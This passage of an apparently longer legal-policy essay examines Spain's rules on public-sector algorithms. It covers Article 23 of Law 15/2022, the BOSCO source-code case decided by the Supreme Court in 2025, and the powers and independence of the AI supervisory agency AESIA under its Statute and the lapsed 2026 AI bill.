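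More than fifty Vox deputies challenged parts of the law, including the clause on formal irregularities, and the Constitutional Court agreed in November 2022 to hear the case. According to *Recurso de inconstitucionalidad n.º 6706-2022* (Tribunal Constitucional, 2022), the challenge did not include Article 23.

#### The Independent Authority for Equal Treatment

The law also creates an Independent Authority for Equal Treatment and Non-Discrimination, which could fill many of the gaps in Article 23. It can investigate especially serious or significant cases on its own initiative, and public bodies must then give it the information it needs, normally within ten days. It can also go to court, including on behalf of groups whose members are too numerous or too hard to identify to be named. This power would be useful in cases involving algorithms, since people whom a program has wrongly scored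 seldom know about each other.

The Authority cannot impose fines and has to ask the state administration to do so. Amendments proposed by Unidas Podemos in May 2021 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2021) would have given it that power and had Parliament choose its head by a three-fifths majority. Under the final law, the government appoints the head, but a committee of Congress can reject the candidate by an absolute majority.

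The government had until January 2023, six months after the law entered into force, to approve the Authority's statute, but it missed the deadline. In the meantime, anyone who suspected that a public algorithm was discriminatory had to rely on the courts, the ombudsman or the administration that used it.

### The BOSCO case

The best-known dispute over a Spanish public algorithm concerns BOSCO, a fairly simple program that electricity suppliers use to check who qualifies for the discounted tariff. It can classify an applicant as a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer, as *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025* explains. A decree and a ministerial order of 2017 set the conditions, and BOSCO is connected to tax and Social Security databases.

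In 2018 the transparency organisation Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy to release BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, the state body that hears complaints about access to information, upheld the request for everything except the code.

Civio has alleged that BOSCO refused the discount to people who were entitled to it, including some widowed pensioners and large families. The specification alone could not show whether this was true, because it describes what the program is supposed to do. A programmer's mistake, such as a missing condition or a wrong income limit, would be in the code.

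#### Why two courts refused

Civio lost before a central administrative court in December 2021 and before the National High Court in April 2024. The Supreme Court sets out the lower courts' reasons in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). The National High Court held that intellectual property law protects programs that the administration owns, and that this alone justified refusing Civio's request.

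The court also relied on a report by a senior IT official at the industry ministry, whose unit runs BOSCO. He warned that attackers could study the code for a flaw nobody else knew about. They might then reach data on applicants' incomes, disabilities or status as victims of gender violence, and the ministry might not notice for some time. The court added that Civio had offered no expert evidence to rebut him.

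The risk is real, but the same argument would justify secrecy for almost any program connected to sensitive data, including most of the programs that decide on benefits. Many widely used programs have public code, and their security does not depend on hiding it.

Civio also argued that keeping the code secret was incompatible with Article 9.3 of the Constitution, which guarantees legality and the publication of rules and prohibits arbitrary action by public authorities. The National High Court accepted the government's answer that BOSCO is only a tool within a procedure. That procedure ends in an administrative act, which a court can review whatever software was used.

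This answer works reasonably well for a single applicant, because the conditions for the discount are public and she knows her own income. She can argue that the refusal was wrong without seeing the code. But it works badly when an error affects thousands of people, because most of them will believe the refusal and never appeal. Someone with the code could find such an error before any applicant sues.

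#### The Supreme Court's judgment

The Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear Civio's appeal. In *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (Civio, 2025), Civio accused the government of using intellectual property as an excuse. The Transparency Council, which had refused access to the code in 2019, withdrew from defending the case. Civio's written appeal, filed in January 2025, included a fallback request for partial access, limited to the algorithm that makes the decision. At the hearing in July, Civio specified that this meant the part or line of code that makes the decision, which it wanted to check for the conditions set by law.

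On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the government must give Civio the source code. According to a published summary, *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) treats access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies, as well as a principle that guides how those bodies act. Civio (2025) reported that the court rejected national security and intellectual property as absolute limits on that right. Competing interests must still be weighed in future requests, but an administration can no longer expect to win just by naming an exception.

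The question before the court concerned Articles 14 and 16 of Law 19/2013, the general transparency law, which limit access to public information and provide for partial access. Article 23 could not have decided the case, because a transitional provision excludes proceedings that began before Law 15/2022 took effect, and Civio's began in 2018. Article 23 and the Charter could have served as background, but the ruling did not depend on either, and Civio would have had the same claim without them.

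This counts against Article 23 as a source of transparency. Although it was written specifically for programs like the one whose code Civio sought, it contains no right of access. Civio's enforceable right to the code came from an ordinary access law that was nine years older and written without algorithms in mind.

### After the judgment

Legal scholars disagree about how much the judgment changed. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, says it consolidates algorithmic transparency in cases involving social rights and vulnerable people. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, also regards it as a guiding precedent, but finds nothing new in how the court weighed the competing interests. He thinks the court got a basic fact about access to the source code wrong.

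Disputes over access to algorithms predated the Supreme Court's judgment. Madrid's city council reviewed earlier decisions by transparency bodies, going back to a September 2016 ruling that upheld two complaints (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025). The Court extended access to include the source code of a program that helps decide who receives public support, despite the government's security objections.

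*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further and argues that public algorithms need the same transparency as regulations, because in practice both settle decisions in advance. The argument fits BOSCO well, because if the code contains a condition missing from the decree, applicants have to meet an unpublished rule. The argument is harder to apply to software that only suggests which files an official should examine first. Publishing the code of a fraud-detection program could also help people evade detection.

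The judgment also leaves it to individuals to request source code. Civio knew that BOSCO existed, had a lawyer and kept going for seven years. Most people do not know which programs public bodies use, so they cannot request the code. A public register would tell them, which is why Valencia's duty to publish a list is useful even though it does not cover source code. Article 23 creates no national register and does not require ministries to publish their impact assessments, or even to record that they have carried any out, so outsiders cannot reliably count them.

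On 12 June 2026, Congress published a government bill on the good use and governance of AI. AEDAF's *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026), a set of amendments from Spain's association of tax advisers, describes the bill's main purpose as adapting Spanish law to the EU AI Act. The bill's preamble aims for AI that is "reliable, ethical and human-centred", wording close to that of Article 23.3.

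## What AESIA was expected to supervise and what it was given

Article 23 names no supervisor, although Parliament had already authorised an AI agency when it passed the article. Additional provision 130 of the budget law for 2022, dated 28 December 2021, authorised the government to promote a law creating AESIA. It described AESIA as a state agency with its own legal personality and assets, autonomy in its management, and administrative powers.

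That law, Law 28/2022 of 21 December on start-ups, followed a year later and authorised AESIA in its seventh additional provision. The government approved the agency's Statute on 22 August 2023. The cabinet had already chosen A Coruña as the agency's seat on 5 December 2022, sixteen days before the start-ups law.

According to the preamble to BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), Spain created AESIA mostly because of the EU. The draft EU AI Act would require each member state to choose a national supervisory authority, and Spain wanted to have one ready in advance. The agency also fulfilled a commitment in the recovery plan, which included the national AI strategy. The preamble does not mention the Digital Rights Charter, the Rider Law or Law 15/2022, so any evidence that AESIA inherited something from them must come from the wording of its tasks.

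### Clauses that reappear in the Statute

The Statute's clearest borrowing is in Article 25(b)(4), which repeats Article 23's criteria for public algorithms almost word for word. Article 23 encourages the use of these criteria, while the Statute requires one of AESIA's departments to report on the impact of AI systems that public bodies use or are developing, including by carrying out impact assessments based on the criteria. The Statute also drops Article 23's exception for what is not technically feasible.

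| Earlier text | AESIA's Statute | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Article 23(1): administrations "will favour" mechanisms against bias and for transparency and accountability | Article 25(b)(4): reports and impact assessments on the same three criteria | A named department has the task, but no timetable |
| Article 23(1): impact assessments for bias "will be promoted" | Article 10.1(c): AESIA promotes assessments covering every unlawful ground of discrimination | Still only promotion |
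| Article 23(4): a quality seal "will be promoted" | Articles 10.1(d), 24 and 26: voluntary certification, with annual prizes | AESIA runs the scheme |
| Charter, section XX.6: conditions for sandboxes | Articles 10.1(a) and 25(a): AESIA promotes test environments | An aim becomes an agency task |
| Charter, section XVIII.6: a right to know about a public body's use of AI | No equivalent | Applicants gain no right |
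| Article 64.4(d): information for works councils | Article 4.1: the Labour Ministry and Labour Inspectorate keep their powers | Enforcement stays where it was |

The wording matches so closely that whoever drafted the Statute probably worked from Law 15/2022. But the Statute did not give AESIA the power to enforce Article 23. Under Article 4.1 of the Statute, AESIA's supervisory and advisory work covers all national and European rules on AI, which presumably include Article 23. Its powers to inspect and punish, however, come only from European rules. If a ministry never tests its software for bias, AESIA can assess the software, but it cannot fine the ministry for disregarding Article 23.

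Article 4 requires AESIA to protect equal treatment, among other interests, with particular attention to equality between women and men. This could reflect Law 15/2022, the Charter or EU law, which all use similar language. Article 10.1(c) is more useful because it refers to discrimination on any ground that Spanish law prohibits. It therefore covers the grounds in Law 15/2022, such as age, without naming that law.

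#### The quality seal

Article 23 did not specify who would award the seal, and the Statute gives that job to AESIA. Its certification department designs and publishes the scheme, develops the procedures with specialised organisations and monitors the certifiers. The director approves annual prizes for entities that obtain the seal. The Statute does not set the standard an AI system must meet to obtain the seal.

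Article 10 describes the certification framework as voluntary and intended for private entities. Article 23 mainly concerns public administrations, so the seal is no longer aimed at the programs that most needed it under that article. The preamble also describes the seal as a stopgap that AESIA would use for voluntary supervision until the EU rules arrived. Binding EU requirements make the seal less necessary, although it could still be useful for systems that the EU AI Act regulates lightly.

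#### Sandboxes

Royal Decree 817/2023 of 8 November 2023 set up a controlled environment in which companies could test whether their systems would comply with the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal. The decree cites the Charter as its inspiration, but AESIA's Statute does not.

The Charter's influence was probably modest even here. The European Commission's proposal had already provided for sandboxes in April 2021, three months before the government presented the Charter, and the requirements to be tested came from that proposal. Most of the substance therefore came from the EU draft, to which the Charter added a national political commitment.

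#### Employment

Article 4.1 preserves the powers of the Labour Ministry and the Labour Inspectorate over employment relations, so enforcement of the works councils' right to information under Article 64.4(d) did not pass to AESIA. Article 4.1 also preserves the powers of the health ministry and the medicines agency in their own field.

AESIA can still have a role in the workplace, because the EU AI Act classes many systems for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk. For the same hiring program, the Inspectorate could check whether the employer had informed the works council, while an AI authority could check whether the program met the Act's requirements.

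AESIA can also give judges technical support in disputes about AI if they ask for it. This would partly answer de la Iglesia Aza's complaint that labour courts lack expertise, though only for disputes that reach a judge. It could help in a case like BOSCO, where the only expert evidence on security came from the government's side.

### Binding reports on public systems, opinions on private ones

Article 26(a)(6) of the Statute allows AESIA, on its own initiative, to supervise AI systems used by public administrations and to issue binding reports on whether a system may start or continue operating. For private systems, Article 26(a)(7) allowed only non-binding reports, with a favourable or unfavourable opinion, until the future AI legislation came into force.

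If a ministry pilots an AI system to select unemployment claims for fraud checks, AESIA has to report on the pilot and can then assess the system for bias. If it finds that the system singles out foreign claimants without good reason, it can issue a binding report to stop it. A bank that used a similar system to select loan applications for extra checks would have received an unfavourable opinion, which it could have ignored.

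The Statute does not explain this difference, which probably comes from its legal rank as a decree. A government can give orders to its own ministries by decree, but it generally needs a statute or an EU regulation to restrict what companies do. According to the preamble, the decree does not affect citizens' rights and duties in any way. That claim would be hard to defend if AESIA could order a bank to switch off its software.

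The rule for private systems may also have applied only briefly. AESIA was only starting work in June 2024, a week after its director was appointed, according to Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its provisions applied later. Read literally, the Statute allowed AESIA to issue these opinions for about six weeks, then left a gap until the relevant EU rules applied. The clause does not let the opinions continue through that gap, though it would make more sense if it did.

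The power over public systems is limited too, because it covers only "AI systems". A program that checks an applicant's income against fixed conditions may not be one, so BOSCO could fall outside it. The impact assessments in Article 25(b)(4) concern "algorithms", as Article 23 does, so they fit such programs better, but they are not expressly binding.

Article 4.2 limits AESIA's supervisory role to matters within the state's competence. A regional government or city council could invoke its autonomy to contest a binding report on its software. An applicant who suspects bias can alert the agency, but the Statute does not entitle her to an investigation or a copy of the result.

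### Can AESIA judge the government's own algorithms?

The main objection to this arrangement is that the parent ministry can outvote everyone else on the agency's governing council. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI automatically chairs AESIA. The council has nine members: the chair, the agency's director, four representatives of the parent ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The secretary of state and the four representatives hold five of the nine seats.

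The council appoints and dismisses the director on the chair's proposal. The director answers to the chair and must follow the ministry's guidelines in running the agency. A director who tried to stop a program the minister had just defended in Parliament would risk being dismissed.

Defenders can point to Article 8, which requires the agency to have full autonomy in exercising its powers and technical independence based on its staff's training, specialisation and professional responsibility. Only public officials, not staff on ordinary employment contracts, may take part in exercising those powers. A challenge to a decision by AESIA's leadership can go straight to court, without an appeal to the minister first. An agency inside the government may also get information from other ministries more easily than an outside body would.

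These safeguards offer some protection in routine cases. An official who measures error rates does not need the minister's approval to report them honestly, and the secretary of state has little reason to protect another ministry's badly designed software. But Article 8 defines autonomy as the ability to manage the resources the agency receives, which is much less than independence from the government. The safeguards are also weakest for the most important decisions, such as ending a program the cabinet wants to keep.

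The government's AI bill supports the objection. The EU AI Act requires the authorities that supervise AI in law enforcement, border control and justice to have special guarantees of independence. For that reason, according to the preamble to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the bill assigned border systems to the data protection agency and AI for the justice system to the judiciary's governing council. The government evidently did not think AESIA could meet the requirement in those two areas. A program that refuses someone a subsidy can also do serious harm, but the bill would have left such programs with AESIA.

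Unlike the law on the equality authority, AESIA's Statute gives Parliament no say in appointments. Parliament receives a general activity report, but only through the ministry.

### The EU AI Act and the lapsed Spanish bill

The EU AI Act applies directly in Spain, but it leaves each country to designate its authorities and set detailed rules on penalties. Countries had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública presented a first draft of the bill in March 2025 and announced an urgent procedure, but the cabinet did not send the bill to Congress until 26 May 2026, almost ten months after the deadline.

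The bill would have divided market surveillance, which means checking AI systems that are already on sale or in use, among several bodies:

- the data protection agency (AEPD) for border management and for biometric identification and categorisation;
- the General Council of the Judiciary for AI in the justice system;
- existing authorities for AI in products they already supervise, and financial supervisors in their own sector;
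- AESIA for everything else.

The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) describes AESIA's role under the bill as single point of contact and general coordinator. Besides fines, the bill provided for measures such as withdrawing a product or disconnecting an AI system. AESIA could also have temporarily stood in for some sectoral authorities that reported a lack of resources.

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública announced an inventory of the AI systems used in administrative procedures. Article 23 does not provide for a national register, and the inventory would have partly made up for this, though only for the state public sector. It would have helped applicants only if they could consult it.

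The bill's preamble also connects AESIA with the earlier texts more openly than the Statute. It describes Spain's AI plans as aligned with the Charter and cites Law 12/2021 as an important national rule on algorithms at work that continues to apply alongside the EU AI Act. La Moncloa's slides for the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), list the Charter and AESIA together among Spain's achievements. This is how the government presented its record in 2026, and it does not show that the Charter shaped a Statute approved three years earlier.

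The bill lapsed before becoming law because Parliament was dissolved after Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called, on 5 October 2026, a general election for 29 November (González Senosiain, 2026, *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*). *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026) also lists AI regulation among the measures lost to the early election. The bill was one of 89 government bills pending at the time, according to *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (Civio, 2026). The new Parliament can consider it only if someone presents it again, and the whole procedure would then start over.

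#### Can AESIA impose fines?

Accounts of AESIA's present powers conflict. According to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026), the agency has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to 35 million euros. The date and amount fit the EU AI Act, whose chapter on penalties began to apply that month and caps fines for prohibited uses of AI at 35 million euros or, for large companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

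The bill's preamble, however, suggests that AESIA did not already have full power to fine, because it describes the bill as the measure that designates Spain's authorities and gives them that power. Spanish administrative law also requires a statute to confer the power to punish, and AESIA's Statute, despite its English name, is a decree. The agency could argue that the EU AI Act and the start-ups law together give it enough authority, but a company facing a large fine would have good grounds to contest that in court.

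The EU AI Act lets each country decide how far its public bodies can be fined. Without a Spanish law on this, AESIA's binding reports are a more secure basis for action against a ministry than fines, because the reports come from the Statute and the lapse of the bill did not affect them.

### What AESIA has done so far

It is unclear whether AESIA has ever issued a binding report on a public algorithm, awarded a quality seal or imposed a fine. However, Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) reports that the agency received Polish and Lithuanian officials in A Coruña in September 2026 and advised them on applying the EU AI Act, as part of a European project.

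The data protection agency has meanwhile acted on both public and workplace systems. In October 2026 it announced warnings to two town councils over video surveillance projects with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). A few weeks earlier, it had warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis*, 2026). Article 64.4(d) covers this kind of tool, but the agency can examine it without a request from a works council.

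AESIA's director called for more transparency and responsibility in AI in Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026), but the agency's own publication rules are rather weak. Article 7 of the Statute requires AESIA to publish its action plans and any other information its chair considers relevant, but not its reports on individual systems. Anyone who wants to know whether the agency has examined a particular ministry's software may have to request the report under the general transparency law, which Civio used to obtain BOSCO's code.
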